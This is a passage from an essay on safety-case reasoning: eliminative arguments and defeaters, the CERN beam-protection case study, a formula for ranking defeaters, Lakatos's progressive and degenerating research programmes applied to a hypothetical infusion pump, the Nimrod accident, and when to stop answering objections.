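R₁ ∨ … ∨ Rₙ *implies* U.

Concluding that U is false because every reason is false would be denying the antecedent again, since the system might be unsafe for some other reason. The engineer also needs the converse,

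U *implies* R₁ ∨ … ∨ Rₙ,

which says that there are no other reasons. The rules of Assurance 2.0 do not supply this second step. Bloomfield and colleagues describe an eliminative argument as one that refutes all the reasons for a fault, but under their published rules, an "or" step whose subclaims are all false leaves the claim above it unsupported. The author has to add the claim that the list is complete, justify it, and only then conclude that the system is not unsafe.

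When a claim sets a maximum rate, causes that each stay below it can still exceed it together. Suppose the permitted rate of pump overdoses is one in 100,000 hours, and software errors, slow sensors and wrong entries each cause one in 200,000 hours. Together they cause three in 200,000 hours, which is above the limit. An eliminative argument should therefore give each cause a share of the permitted rate and show that the cause stays within it.

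Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge that a list of doubts may be incomplete. In the keypad argument mentioned earlier, they list three design errors that could cause wrong entries: pressing two keys at once, ambiguous markings, and a single press that registers twice. They add another defeater, that there may be other errors. In slides titled *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, Goodenough (2015) says that an eliminative argument identifies all sources of doubt. But Goodenough and colleagues conceded in the earlier paper that people can always think of more, and that in practice they stop when no further doubt seems credible.

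Eliminative argumentation depends on a good search for hazards as much as an ordinary safety case does. Its main advantage may be its effect on the people searching. Hobbs says the method puts confirmation bias to good use, because the engineer's task is to argue that the system is unsafe.

### What "7 of 10 defeaters eliminated" means

Goodenough and colleagues express confidence as the number of identified doubts that engineers have eliminated. They write 4|6, read as "4 out of 6", for the claim that the keypad's markings are unambiguous. The claim has two pieces of evidence: an expert review that found no ambiguities, and logs that show no user errors. These are the six doubts:

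1. The experts reviewed an old design.
2. Their review process was poor.
3. The logs are inaccurate.
4. There were too few trials.
5. The users were untypical.
6. The conditions of use were untypical.

The engineers have eliminated the first four.

Goodenough and colleagues insist that the notation is not a fraction, although it looks like one, and that it has little or nothing to do with the probability that the claim is true. If a pump manufacturer reports 7|10, it has identified ten reasons for doubt and resolved seven of them. This does not mean that the pump has a 70% chance of being safe, because the seven could be minor questions about paperwork, and the remaining three could include the problem of gravity emptying the bag.

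The numbers also depend on how people divide up their doubts. Suppose the manufacturer splits one eliminated defeater, "the sensor may be slow", into four, one each for cold, hot, old and dirty sensors. Then 7|10 becomes 10|13 without any new work. A manufacturer that stopped looking for doubts after the first seven could report 7|7. Goodenough and colleagues themselves say the total is not very interesting and readers should look at the remaining doubts. In the keypad case, a regulator should ask who the users were and whether they resembled the people who will use the device in hospitals.

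It is also unclear whether eliminating a defeater should make us more confident than we were before anyone raised it. Goodenough and colleagues think that confidence increases as doubts are removed. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, leave open whether it only returns to its earlier level. The answer probably depends on what people had assumed. If the pump's engineers had never considered gravity, refuting the nurse's objection might only restore confidence that was already too high. If they had worried that some such problem might exist, ruling this one out gives them a reason to be more confident.

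### Experience at CERN and elsewhere

The most detailed public test of eliminative argumentation concerns the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its particle beams. The collider sends two beams around a 27-kilometre ring, and an unstable beam can damage the machine. When the protection system detects a problem, it has to divert the beams into a block of graphite within 400 microseconds.

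A doctoral student and three engineers from Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian safety company, wrote a safety case for this system from public documents. One claim is that a component called the interlock will pass on the order to dump the beams within 100 microseconds. One defeater is that the interlock may fail to do this if the loop that carries the signal is damaged. The evidence refutes this defeater because the loop carries a continuous signal that permits the beams to run. If the loop breaks, the signal stops and the system dumps the beams.

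The defeaters also exposed connections between parts of the argument that different people had written. One branch contained the claim that absorbers would safely absorb stray particles. Somebody objected that they might not if the particles were packed too densely, and the absorbers could not control the density. The answer was in another branch, about the monitors that check the beam. Viger, Joyce and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, count six such links, all beneath defeaters.

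Three senior experts from CERN reviewed the 105 defeaters and judged that 104 were relevant. The public documents at least partly addressed 94 of these, leaving ten. *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large*, an earlier report on the project by Millet, Diemert and colleagues, described ten defeaters as exposing unmitigated risks. Viger and colleagues conclude only that the public documents they used did not describe the ten in detail. CERN may have dealt with some of them in documents that the team had not seen, as it had with others during the review.

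Viger and colleagues also report a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.94. The precision is 1 because CERN agreed with all 102 defeaters the team had considered relevant. The team had set aside three more as irrelevant, but CERN thought two of those were relevant. These two count as misses in the recall, along with three claims that CERN turned into defeaters and one defeater that it added, so the team found 102 out of 108. But the 108 include only objections that the team or CERN noticed, and nobody knows how many both missed. The system was also already running and well documented, and Viger and colleagues expect lower scores for a system still in development.

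The work took about 92 working days, whereas the protection system took ten years and an estimated $200 million to build. A safety case can therefore take little effort compared with the system, but its value depends on what people do with it. Viger and colleagues describe changes to the safety case rather than to the collider.

Simon Diemert and Jeff Joyce of Critical Systems Labs reported in 2020 on using eliminative argumentation for seven industrial systems: four in cars, two on railways and one for industrial control. The cases ranged from 14 to 513 nodes. According to Viger and colleagues, Diemert and Joyce found that the method increased confidence in the cases and helped independent assessors. However, they presented these lessons informally and did not publish the full cases. Their company also makes software for the method, so results from people with less of a stake in it would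 be useful.

More than one company uses defeaters. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners and found that defeaters were among the most common ways of assessing confidence in a case. The practitioners were more suspicious of methods that produce numbers.

### Two other ways to represent a dispute

Goal Structuring Notation has a "dialectic extension" for recording challenges. As Yu and colleagues describe it, a reviewer can challenge any part of an argument with a counter-argument or additional facts, and can mark that part as defeated. A reviewer can also challenge the link between two nodes, which makes it easy to object that good evidence does not support the claim above it.

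The extension differs from Assurance 2.0 mainly in how it handles a challenge once it has been recorded. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the extension has no value for "unsupported", and its standard leaves experts to decide how far a defeat spreads and whether to keep old challenges in the finished case. This flexibility suits a small team whose members talk to each other, but in a case with 500 nodes, somebody could easily forget to trace an objection up to the top claim.

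A more abstract approach comes from the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, who in 1995 proposed ignoring what arguments say and recording only which ones attack which others. The most cautious of Dung's methods for deciding between them has two rules:

- Accept an argument if you have rejected all its attackers, or if it has none.
- Reject an argument if you have accepted at least one of its attackers.

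Anything that neither rule settles remains undecided. Consider three arguments about the pump:

- **K:** the pump rarely causes overdoses.
- **L:** gravity can empty the bag when the motor is stopped. (This attacks K.)
- **M:** a new valve closes when the motor stops. (This attacks L.)

Nothing attacks M, so we accept it. We therefore reject L, which M attacks. L was K's only attacker, so we accept K. M's attack on L has reinstated K. If an engineer now points out that dried drug can jam the clamp and the valve together, this new argument attacks M. We then reject M, accept L and reject K.

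Dung's method accepts M because nobody has attacked it. In Assurance 2.0, M without evidence would be only a doubt about L, which would leave both L and K unsupported. To reinstate K, the manufacturer would have to show that L is false for the new pump, for example by testing the valve. Assurance 2.0's rule is safer when one side has a commercial interest in the answer.

Dung's method is more useful when a dispute is circular. If two laboratories each say that the other's test results are unreliable, and nothing else favours either of them, the method leaves both claims undecided. Methods of this kind work out what to conclude when arguments conflict. Bloomfield and colleagues did not adopt one because they want Assurance 2.0 to identify the disputed parts of a case so that somebody can resolve the conflict before the case is finished.

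### Which defeaters to resolve first

The author of a safety case must eventually deal with every defeater, but the order affects how much work goes to waste. If the system is already in use, it also affects how long people are exposed to an undiscovered danger. Barrett and colleagues suggest three steps:

1. Start with defeaters that challenge the reasoning.
2. Continue with those that would require the largest changes to the argument or the system.
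3. Give the rest a score, and investigate those with the highest scores first.

In the pump case, the first step gives priority to the gravity problem, because the argument missed that route to an overdose. The second gives priority to the objection that the motor and the sensor depend on the same software, because fixing this may require a new circuit. It makes sense to settle that objection before repeating 500 bench trials, since a new circuit could make the results obsolete.

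For the third step, Barrett and colleagues propose the formula

score = (*w*ₚ*P* + *w*ᵢ*I*) / (*w*ₑ*E*).

*P* is the probability that the investigation will sustain the defeater, *I* is the increase in confidence in the top claim if the investigation refutes the defeater, and *E* is the effort required. All three are between 0 and 1, and the *w*s are weights the team chooses.

Their example is part of a safety case for an advanced AI system that criminals might use for cyberattacks. The developer claims that it could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. One defeater is that earlier attacks of new kinds went undetected for weeks. Another is that managers under pressure to keep the system running might not follow the shutdown procedure. With all the weights set to 1 and invented values for the rest, the scores are

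(0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38 for slow detection, and

(0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85 for the shutdown procedure.

The team should therefore investigate slow detection first.

One weakness of the formula is that *P* and *I* are reasons to investigate that apply to different outcomes, since confidence increases only if the defeater turns out to be false. Another is that adding them allows a defeater to score highly without affecting the top claim. With *P* = 0.9, *I* = 0 and *E* = 0.5, the score is 1.8, higher than either of the scores above. Barrett and colleagues recognise that *P* dominates in their example and recommend checking how the choice of weights affects the result.

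Barrett and colleagues include weights partly so that a team with few resources can give more importance to effort, but doubling the weight on effort, *w*ₑ, halves every score and so leaves the ranking unchanged. Raising *E* to a higher power would do what they intend. With *E*² in place of *E*, slow detection would score 2.31 and the shutdown procedure 1.06, so the easier investigation would have a larger lead.

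The formula also treats defeaters as independent, although one test may resolve several of them. A week of trials with the pump's current sensor could resolve the objection about the outdated report and show whether the sensor is slow on the wards. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that assessing some defeaters as a group may be better.

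## Telling real repairs from defensive ones with Lakatos's research programmes

A system may have a long record of answered objections because engineers have tested it hard, or because its maker is good at explaining incidents away. A reviewer who checks the answers one at a time may be unable to tell which, since each answer can be reasonable by itself. Scientists have a similar problem with theories that survive one failed prediction after another, and Lakatos's later work suggests judging the whole series of changes to a theory.

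### Popper's criterion and Duhem's difficulty

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed that a theory is scientific only if someone can specify observations that would prove it wrong. In a paper in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), Lakatos describes the code of honesty that goes with this proposal. The code requires scientists to name an experiment in advance and give up the theory if the result contradicts it.

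The physicist Pierre Duhem had already pointed out a difficulty, which is that a theory rarely predicts anything by itself. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation do not tell an astronomer where Mercury will be tonight. The astronomer also needs the masses, positions and speeds of the planets, and has to assume that no other large body is affecting the orbit. Write H for the theory, A₁ to Aₙ for these auxiliary assumptions, and O for the predicted observation. If the prediction fails, the astronomer can argue:

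(H ∧ A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ) → O

¬O

Therefore ¬(H ∧ A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ).

This form of argument is called modus tollens, and it is valid. But its conclusion is equivalent to

¬H ∨ ¬A₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬Aₙ,

which says only that at least one of the statements is false. The astronomer still has to choose which one to give up, just as Laches did when Socrates showed that his beliefs conflicted.

Astronomers faced this choice with Mercury's orbit. The point where the planet comes closest to the Sun moves round slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts from the known planets. Astronomers could blame the theory or the assumption that they knew of every large body nearby. Blaming the assumption had worked in 1846, when they explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by supposing that there was an unknown planet, and then found Neptune. They looked for another planet close to the Sun and never found one, but they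 kept Newton's theory for decades until Einstein's general relativity explained the discrepancy.

Lakatos imagines how long a physicist could keep up such a defence without blaming Newton's theory. A planet strays from its predicted path, so the physicist proposes that an unseen planet is pulling on it. A bigger telescope finds nothing, so the physicist proposes that a cloud of dust is hiding the unseen planet. A satellite finds no cloud, so the physicist suggests that a magnetic field may have disturbed the satellite's instruments.

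All these proposals replace the assumption that nothing else relevant is at work. In the invented pump case, the side claim that subclaims A to C cover every route to an overdose plays the same role as that assumption. Lakatos explains that we can test such an assumption by thinking of specific influences that might be at work and checking for each one. If many of them turn out to be absent, we have some reason to trust the assumption. Engineers do much the same when they search for hazards.

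### Lakatos's hard core and protective belt

Lakatos thought that scientists were right to keep Newton's theory even though it failed to predict Mercury's orbit correctly, so he needed a standard that allowed this without allowing every excuse. He proposed judging a research programme, which is a series of theories that share central theses, called the hard core. When a prediction fails, scientists keep the hard core and change the auxiliary assumptions around it, which he called the protective belt.

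A programme also has two sets of working rules. The negative heuristic is a rule against blaming the hard core for a failed prediction. The positive heuristic is a set of suggestions for developing the belt, often before any observation requires it. Newton began with a single planet, treated as a point, moving round a fixed Sun. He then let the Sun move, added more planets, gave them size and spin, and allowed for the pull between them. He knew that the early versions were false and roughly how he would replace them.

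A series of theories is progressive if it meets two conditions:

1. Each new version predicts something that people did not already expect.
2. Some of these predictions turn out to be true.

Each version must also keep the successes of the one before. If a series fails either condition, Lakatos calls it degenerating. He does not require every prediction to succeed at once, and a programme can survive several failures if it has a success now and then.

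The prediction of Halley's comet was a success of this kind. Edmond Halley used Newton's mechanics to calculate that a comet seen in 1682 would return around the end of 1758, and it did, 16 years after his death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that earlier astronomers might have noticed that a comet appeared at regular intervals, but they could not have predicted its time and place so exactly.

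Mercury's orbit is a problem for Lakatos's first condition. The orbit's oddity was already well known when Einstein explained it, so the explanation did not count as a new prediction, although scientists thought it strong evidence for his theory. Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos, proposed an amendment that Lakatos accepted. Under the amendment, a known fact can count as new for a programme if nobody designed the programme's hard core to explain it and no rival predicts it. Einstein had developed general relativity to solve other problems, so Mercury was an independent test. The amendment is useful for safety cases because much of the evidence about a system in service is already on record.

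Lakatos also distinguishes three ways in which a repair can be ad hoc. It may predict nothing new, its new predictions may all fail, or some may succeed even though the repairs share no common idea. He needed the third category partly because anyone could avoid the first two by attaching an unrelated prediction to a failing theory. A pump manufacturer could do this by answering an overdose with a software update that also improved battery life. The battery might last longer, as predicted, but that would be no evidence about overdoses.

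### How the parts correspond in a safety case

In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, Rae, Provan, Aboelssaad and colleagues (2020) use Lakatos's scheme to judge safety research. They list safety cases among the ideas that began with interesting predictions and then stalled. Researchers added a theory of argument, a notation and extensive guidance, but hardly tested whether safety cases make systems safer. Rae and colleagues make the same criticism of STAMP, Nancy Leveson's accident model, which they describe as almost unchanged since 2004.

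They apply the scheme to fields of research. Applying it to successive versions of one safety case is a further step, which depends on an analogy like this:

| Lakatos's term | In Newton's programme | In the pump case |
|---|---|---|
| Hard core | The laws of motion and gravitation | The top claim |
| Protective belt | The number, masses and positions of the planets | Assumptions, operating limits and mitigations such as valves |
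| Negative heuristic | Do not blame the laws | Answer each defeater without giving up the top claim |
| Positive heuristic | Add planets, then size, spin and mutual attraction | Carry out a planned series of hazard analyses and tests |

A top claim that did not start out as a hard core can become one if the manufacturer answers every defeater by changing something else. That may be the right response. If a sensor is too slow, the manufacturer should fit a faster one and does not necessarily need to weaken the top claim.

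Manufacturers are also unlikely to announce that their top claim is beyond criticism. Lakatos said that scientists make the hard core irrefutable by decision, but Allan (2016), in *Imre Lakatos: A Critical Appraisal*, agrees with Alan Musgrave that this is bad history. Some people suggested changing Newton's law of gravitation to deal with anomalies, and Allan thinks most physicists kept the law because the changes would have made gravity harder to understand. A pump's top claim may similarly survive because of what depends on it, such as a licence or a sales contract.

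Lakatos admitted that we can identify a programme's hard core only in hindsight. Reviewers can identify a safety case's hard core from its version history, by looking for the claims that stayed the same while everything around them changed.

The analogy is weaker in one respect, because Newton's laws predict nothing without a protective belt, whereas the pump's top claim gives a rate of overdoses that a hospital can measure. Combined with the assumptions that the hospital records overdoses correctly and that nurses use the pump within its operating limits, this claim predicts few recorded overdoses. If the hospital records six in 200,000 hours, the manufacturer can still blame either assumption, or bad luck, since no number of overdoses strictly contradicts a claim about a rate. Lakatos notes that scientists who test such claims must decide on a rejection rule, which specifies the result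 they will treat as a refutation. Those testing the pump's claim should do so before seeing the records.

### A test for a series of repairs

Lakatos's conditions suggest four questions to ask about each repair, and then about the series:

1. What does the repaired case predict, apart from the facts that people used to design the repair?
2. Would this prediction probably fail if the repair did not work?
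3. Has anyone checked it, and what did they find?
4. Does the case still cover the uses it covered before?

Suppose a drug bag hung one metre above a patient emptied by gravity, and the manufacturer adds a valve to prevent this. Engineers should recreate the incident with the valve, since a valve that fails that test is useless. But the manufacturer designed the valve for those conditions, so the engineers should also try a higher bag, a thinner drug and a valve that has spent six months on a ward.

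The fourth question is more lenient about operating limits than Lakatos would be. By his standard, a theory that covers less than its predecessor is a step backwards. A hospital may sensibly accept a pump with a narrower use if the restriction prevents overdoses, but the restriction should produce predictions of its own. If the software prevents the pump from starting without a scanned barcode, the logs should show no infusions without a scan, and spot checks should find that the barcodes belong to the right bags.

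The series of repairs needs a further check, because repairs that each pass the test may still be unrelated. If five incidents have led to five unrelated fixes, the manufacturer may not understand why the pump causes overdoses. A sixth incident would then be unsurprising, even if all five fixes work.

### Two histories of the pump

In both invented histories, hospitals use the pump for 100,000 hours a year. Gravity empties a bag about once every 20,000 hours, so there are about five overdoses a year, but the top claim allows only one.

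In the degenerating history, the manufacturer responds each year by changing the manual.

| Year | Overdoses | Explanation and repair | What happened to the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Nurses hung the bags too high, so the manual sets a limit of 50 cm | Nobody tested it, and lower bags emptied in year 2 |
| 2 | 5 | The clamps were old, so the manual says to replace them every two years | Nobody tested it, and newer clamps failed in year 3 |
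| 3 | 5 | Staff used the wrong disinfectant on the clamps, so the manual names another | Nobody has tested it |

The manufacturer classes all these overdoses as misuse, including those that happened before the relevant rule existed. After three years, it reports no overdoses within the pump's operating limits. The hospitals have counted 15 overdoses in 300,000 hours, five times the permitted rate.

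The first two repairs did make new predictions: that low bags would not empty, and that newer clamps would not fail. Both predictions were false, and patients found this out. The third explanation could still be true. The manufacturer could test it cheaply by washing some clamps in each disinfectant and comparing them. After two failures, a regulator should insist on seeing the results before accepting the new manual.

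In the progressive history, the engineers respond to the first five overdoses by proposing that the drug flows whenever the clamp fails and the bag is above the patient, whether or not the motor is running. If so, flow through an open clamp in a bench test should roughly double when they double the height of the bag, and it does. There should also be earlier cases that nobody recognised. The engineers search the previous year's nursing notes for bags that ran out early although the pump had recorded that its motor was off, and find five. The pump's safety record now looks worse, but the explanation has passed a test using facts that the engineers didn't use to develop it.

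The engineers then add the valve described earlier, which closes when the motor stops, and predict that it will rarely fail at the same time as the clamp. To test this, they let the drug dry inside the clamp until it jams. The valve then sticks half the time, which is too often for the top claim to be true.

They move the valve to a part of the tube that nurses replace with every bag, so that dried drug cannot build up in it. In 400 more trials with jammed clamps, the new valve sticks three times. The true failure rate could be as high as about 2%, but even then a bag would empty only once in a million hours. Hospitals use the new pump for 300,000 hours without an overdose from this cause. If the new valve had made no difference, we would expect 15 overdoses in that time, and the chance of seeing none would be less than one in a million.

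The engineers work out from the same explanation that the drug could also flow while a nurse lifts the tube out of the pump. They reproduce this on a bench and fix it before any hospital reports it. Finding a defeater without waiting for an incident is the best sign of a progressive series. The engineers' first valve failed its test, but a failed prediction does not make the series degenerating. They tested the valve before patients depended on it and changed the design when it failed.

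### Tests that continue in service

Engineers can also keep testing a system for as long as it is in use. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each attached to a claim in the safety case. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the evidence no longer supports the claim, and somebody has to find out why, even if nobody has been hurt. The engineer Philip Koopman, who led the drafting of the standard, has written extensively about these indicators.

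An indicator is therefore a rejection rule that the manufacturer sets in advance. For the pump's top claim, the rule might be to reject the claim if there are four or more overdoses in a year. A pump that caused overdoses at the permitted rate would reach this threshold by chance about once in 50 years, while one that caused five times as many would reach it in about three years out of four.

Indicators for the protective belt can give earlier warning than indicators for the top claim. Showing with 95% confidence that the top claim is true takes 300,000 hours without an overdose, or three years of use. A hospital could test 300 valves in a week, and if none failed, the test would show with the same confidence that fewer than 1% stick. Other indicators could count frozen programs, typed doses and bags that run out early.

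Hawkins recommends planning this monitoring while writing the safety case, because each challenge to the argument suggests what to watch for. One challenge to his insulin pump case is that its list of hazards may be incomplete, so he asks for a way for users to report new hazards, and for evidence that they know about it. Manufacturers need these reports because they can only set indicators for problems they have thought of. For example, nobody would have measured how often gravity emptied a bag before the nurse reported that it could.

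Manufacturers can also explain indicators away. If the threshold for stuck valves rises from 1% to 2% after a bad month, and then to 3%, the indicator no longer tests anything. A safety case should therefore keep the old thresholds on record, with the date and reason for each change.

### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review*, the 2009 report of the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that leaking fuel had most probably caught fire on a hot-air pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, which was supposed to identify such dangers. But the review found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for about 30 years.

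According to Hawkins, Haddon-Cave thought a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. The actual safety case missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

In Lakatos's terms, the claim that the Nimrod was safe had become a hard core before anyone wrote the argument for it. Thirty years of flying is real evidence, but it mainly supports the prediction that the next flight will be like the others, which everybody already expected. It is much weaker evidence against the possibility of a fire that needs a leak and a hot surface in the same place. Testing the claim meant looking for places where fuel could reach a hot pipe, and people who already believed the aircraft was safe had little reason to look carefully.

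### Whether to protect a claim when lives depend on it

Scientists can have good reason to protect a hard core. In 1815 the physician William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements were whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Chemists measured chlorine's at 35.5. Prout's supporters blamed impure samples, which sounds like an excuse. In 1860 one leading chemist declared the theory without foundation. But early in the twentieth century, scientists discovered that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of atoms with different weights, which chemical methods could not separate. Lakatos concludes that chemists never had a rational reason to abandon Prout's programme. Popper also accepted that scientists who give up a theory too easily will never find out how good it is.

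Patients cannot wait a century for an answer the way chemists could. But for Lakatos, rejecting a programme means ceasing to work on it, so after hospitals stop using a pump, engineers can keep working on it in the laboratory and believing in its design. Protecting the core is reasonable at this stage, when a mistake would mainly affect the people who paid for the research.

The situation is different once patients depend on the pump. Hawkins writes that after a serious challenge to a safety case, the operator may have to restrict the system or stop using it during the investigation. Restricting the pump's use lets the manufacturer defend its claim while reducing the risk to patients if the claim is wrong.

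Lakatos also held that scientists do not refute a theory until they have a better one, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that he thought they should always wait for a rival. A hospital faces a similar problem if the pump causes an overdose once in 20,000 hours and the only alternative is a manual drip that causes one in 10,000 hours. Withdrawing the pump would double the number of overdoses, so the hospital should probably keep using it until something better is available. But the lack of a better alternative does not justify keeping the top claim of one overdose in 100,000 hours, which is false. The manufacturer should withdraw that claim and tell the hospital the real rate, so that the hospital can compare the pump with the drip.

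### Feyerabend's objection

Lakatos's friend and critic Paul Feyerabend thought that the standard had no force. In his chapter of the Lakatos and Musgrave volume, he points out that a degenerating series may be the start of a much longer period of progress. Unless Lakatos sets a time limit, scientists can never be wrong to continue. If he sets one, they can ask why they should not wait a little longer. Lakatos had made much the same objection to giving up a theory after one failed prediction.

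Reversals of this kind happen. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that environmental explanations of group differences in IQ scores were a degenerating programme. In 1987 James Flynn published evidence of large rises in scores from one generation to the next, which genetic differences could not explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the episode as a case where applying Lakatos's method damaged the method's own credibility.

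Lakatos replied that his standard is for appraising research programmes, not for telling scientists what to do. He allowed them to continue with a degenerating programme as long as they admit that it is degenerating and say which predictions have failed. Feyerabend compared this to a police force that can call people criminals but never arrest them. Lakatos planned a full response but died in 1974, and according to the encyclopedia, his surviving letters contain no developed answer.

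Lakatos's reply is still useful for safety cases. Manufacturers often avoid publishing each repair with its prediction and the result, and a manufacturer that had to do so could not easily hide the degenerating history described above. But a regulator also has to decide whether hospitals may keep using the pump, and for that it needs the time limit that Lakatos would not give.

A regulator can set a time limit by working out how many extra overdoses the delay would cause. In the degenerating history, the pump causes five overdoses in 100,000 hours, four more than the top claim allows. At 100,000 hours of use a year, that is one extra overdose every three months. If the regulator is willing to accept one extra overdose while the manufacturer looks for a repair, the limit is three months. The manufacturer may ask for a fourth month, as Feyerabend would expect, and it may be about to succeed.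 The regulator can answer that the manufacturer may keep working on a repair without using the pump on patients, and can apply again when it has a repair that has passed its tests.

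## Deciding when enough objections have been answered

Reviewers could look for objections to a safety case indefinitely, so its author and the regulator need a rule for when to stop. Bloomfield and Rushby stop when the case is indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the judgement. They took this standard from a philosophical debate about what it takes to know something.

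### Being right by luck

Philosophers since Plato have often analysed knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described two cases in which someone has a justified true belief but does not seem to have knowledge. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, illustrates this with an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and concludes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but only because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago.

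The manufacturer of the hypothetical pump would be right in the same way if it relied on the bench trials of the outdated flow sensor and the new sensor happened to be just as fast. But it would have approved a slow sensor by the same reasoning.

Several philosophers responded that knowledge also requires a justification with no defeaters. "The clock has stopped" is a defeater for Alice's belief. This requirement was too strict. In a standard example, we see Tom Grabit steal a library book. Unknown to us, his mother says that he is away and that his identical twin is in the library. Her statement would defeat our belief if we heard it, but she has dementia and there is no twin. We do seem to know that Tom stole the book, so philosophers changed the requirement to having no *undefeated* defeaters. But something could defeat the defeater's defeater, and so on without end.

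Rushby leaves the debate at that point, because engineers can check whether a belief is true only by examining its justification. In his version, a case is indefeasible if there is no new information that would make us retract our belief in it "or, more realistically, we cannot imagine any". With that qualification, the standard depends on what reviewers can imagine rather than on the pump itself. Before the nurse mentioned that gravity can empty a drug bag, the engineers' case might have met the realistic standard but failed the strict one, because the contrary information already existed.

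### Whether anyone can meet the standard

A safety case that nobody has reviewed has no open objections, so having no open objections is not enough. The author also needs conclusive reasoning steps, strong evidence, and reason to think that people have searched properly for defeaters.

No amount of testing covers every situation, so a critic could otherwise dismiss any test evidence as incomplete. Rushby therefore separates two kinds of defeater. A noetic defeater is something wrong or missing that removes the value of the evidence altogether, such as using the wrong sensor in the trials. A graduated defeater is a matter of degree, such as running 500 trials instead of 5,000. Whoever makes the safety argument must eliminate every noetic defeater but only has to manage the graduated ones, by testing more or adding another kind of evidence.

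Nobody can know they have thought of every possible objection. The philosopher Carl Hempel raised a similar problem for scientific laws. A metal bar expands in proportion to the rise in its temperature unless a rigid casing holds it or somebody is hammering one end, and the list of exceptions has no clear limit. Rushby's answer, as with lists of hazards, is to make completeness a separate claim with its own evidence, though this still leaves some uncertainty.

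His answer also works better for some systems than for others. Rushby notes that current methods rely on engineers listing the possibilities at design time, which is realistic for an airliner but much harder for a self-driving car on a busy road.

Another worry is that reviewers will keep inventing far-fetched objections. Rushby expects these to become easier to dismiss as a case nears completion, because the author will already have recorded an answer to most of them. So if new objections still need new arguments or tests, the case is probably not finished.

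An author can therefore meet the standard honestly and still be wrong. A regulator should treat "this case is indefeasible" as a report on a search for objections, and ask who searched, how they searched and what objections they were still finding when they stopped.

### The stopping rule and residual risks

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) requires that, by the final assessment, developers have resolved every defeater or accepted it as a residual risk.

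Accepting a risk takes much less work than refuting a defeater, so the rule would be worthless if developers could accept risks freely. Bloomfield and Rushby require developers to consider how likely they are to be wrong in treating the doubt as harmless, and the worst that could happen if they are. The combination of the two must be below a threshold, and developers must also consider how many similar risks there are. Bloomfield and Rushby sort risks into four levels, illustrated here with the pump, which is allowed to cause at most one overdose in 100,000 hours.

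| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | Too large to accept even on its own | Gravity empties a bag once in 20,000 hours |
| Minor | Acceptable on its own, but many together might not be | The clamp and the new valve both fail, at most once in a million hours |
| Manageable | A group of minor risks that is acceptable in total | Five such risks, together at most once in 200,000 hours |
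| Negligible | Acceptable however many there are | Warnings about the layout of the program's code |

Only manageable and negligible risks may remain at the end. The developers must keep count of the minor ones, because ten risks that would each cause one overdose in a million hours would together use up the whole permitted rate.

To justify the second row, the writer would cite the 400 trials, in which the valve stuck three times, and explain why they resemble conditions on a ward. The writer would also state that the patient could receive the whole bag. The top claim counts every dose above 110% equally, so a low rate does not by itself make a fatal overdose acceptable. It would be sensible to add who accepted the risk and what would reopen the question, such as a second stuck valve in any month.

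### Weighing a test that the system has passed

A developer who wants to stop testing has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough. One way to measure its strength comes from I. J. Good, who used it with Alan Turing to break codes during the Second World War. For evidence E and a claim C, Good's measure is

log [P(E|C) / P(E|¬C)].

P(E|C) is the probability of getting the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E|¬C) is the probability of getting it if the claim is false. The result is positive if the evidence supports the claim, zero if it makes no difference and negative if it counts against the claim.

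Suppose a good sensor has a 0.95 chance of passing either of two tests. If a defective sensor has a 0.60 chance of passing the first, the ratio of the two chances is about 1.6 and its base-10 logarithm is 0.2. If a defective sensor has only a 0.05 chance of passing the second, the ratio is 19 and the logarithm is 1.28. Someone who began with even odds would be 61% confident that the sensor was good if it passed the first test, or 95% confident if it passed the second instead.

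Final confidence also depends on how confident people were to begin with. A manufacturer that was already 95% sure of its sensor would be 97% sure after the weaker test, although the test provided very little evidence. This is why Bloomfield and Rushby assess the weight of the evidence separately from confidence in the claim.

Logarithms of independent results can be added, so seven passes on the weaker test would outweigh one on the stronger. But repeated tests are seldom independent. If the sensor becomes slow only with age, a new one will pass all seven times. Bloomfield and Rushby show that a second piece of evidence helps most when it would be surprising given the first alone but expected if the claim is also true. After several successful bench tests, another success is no surprise, so the developer should look for a different kind of evidence, such as an analysis of the sensor's design.

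Improving a test can also be more useful than repeating it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, model software testing with invented probabilities. Correct software passes 98.5% of the time and incorrect software 33.1%, a ratio of about 3. The weak point is the test oracle, which decides whether the software gave the right answer. When they require a specification that is easy to test against, incorrect software passes only 13.3% of the time, and the ratio rises to 7.5.

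In a real case, somebody has to estimate how often a defective system would pass. Rushby concedes that such numbers are hard to justify and expects that engineers will usually judge the evidence without calculating. Even a rough guess is useful if it makes them ask what a defective pump would have done in the same test.

### Adding up the doubts

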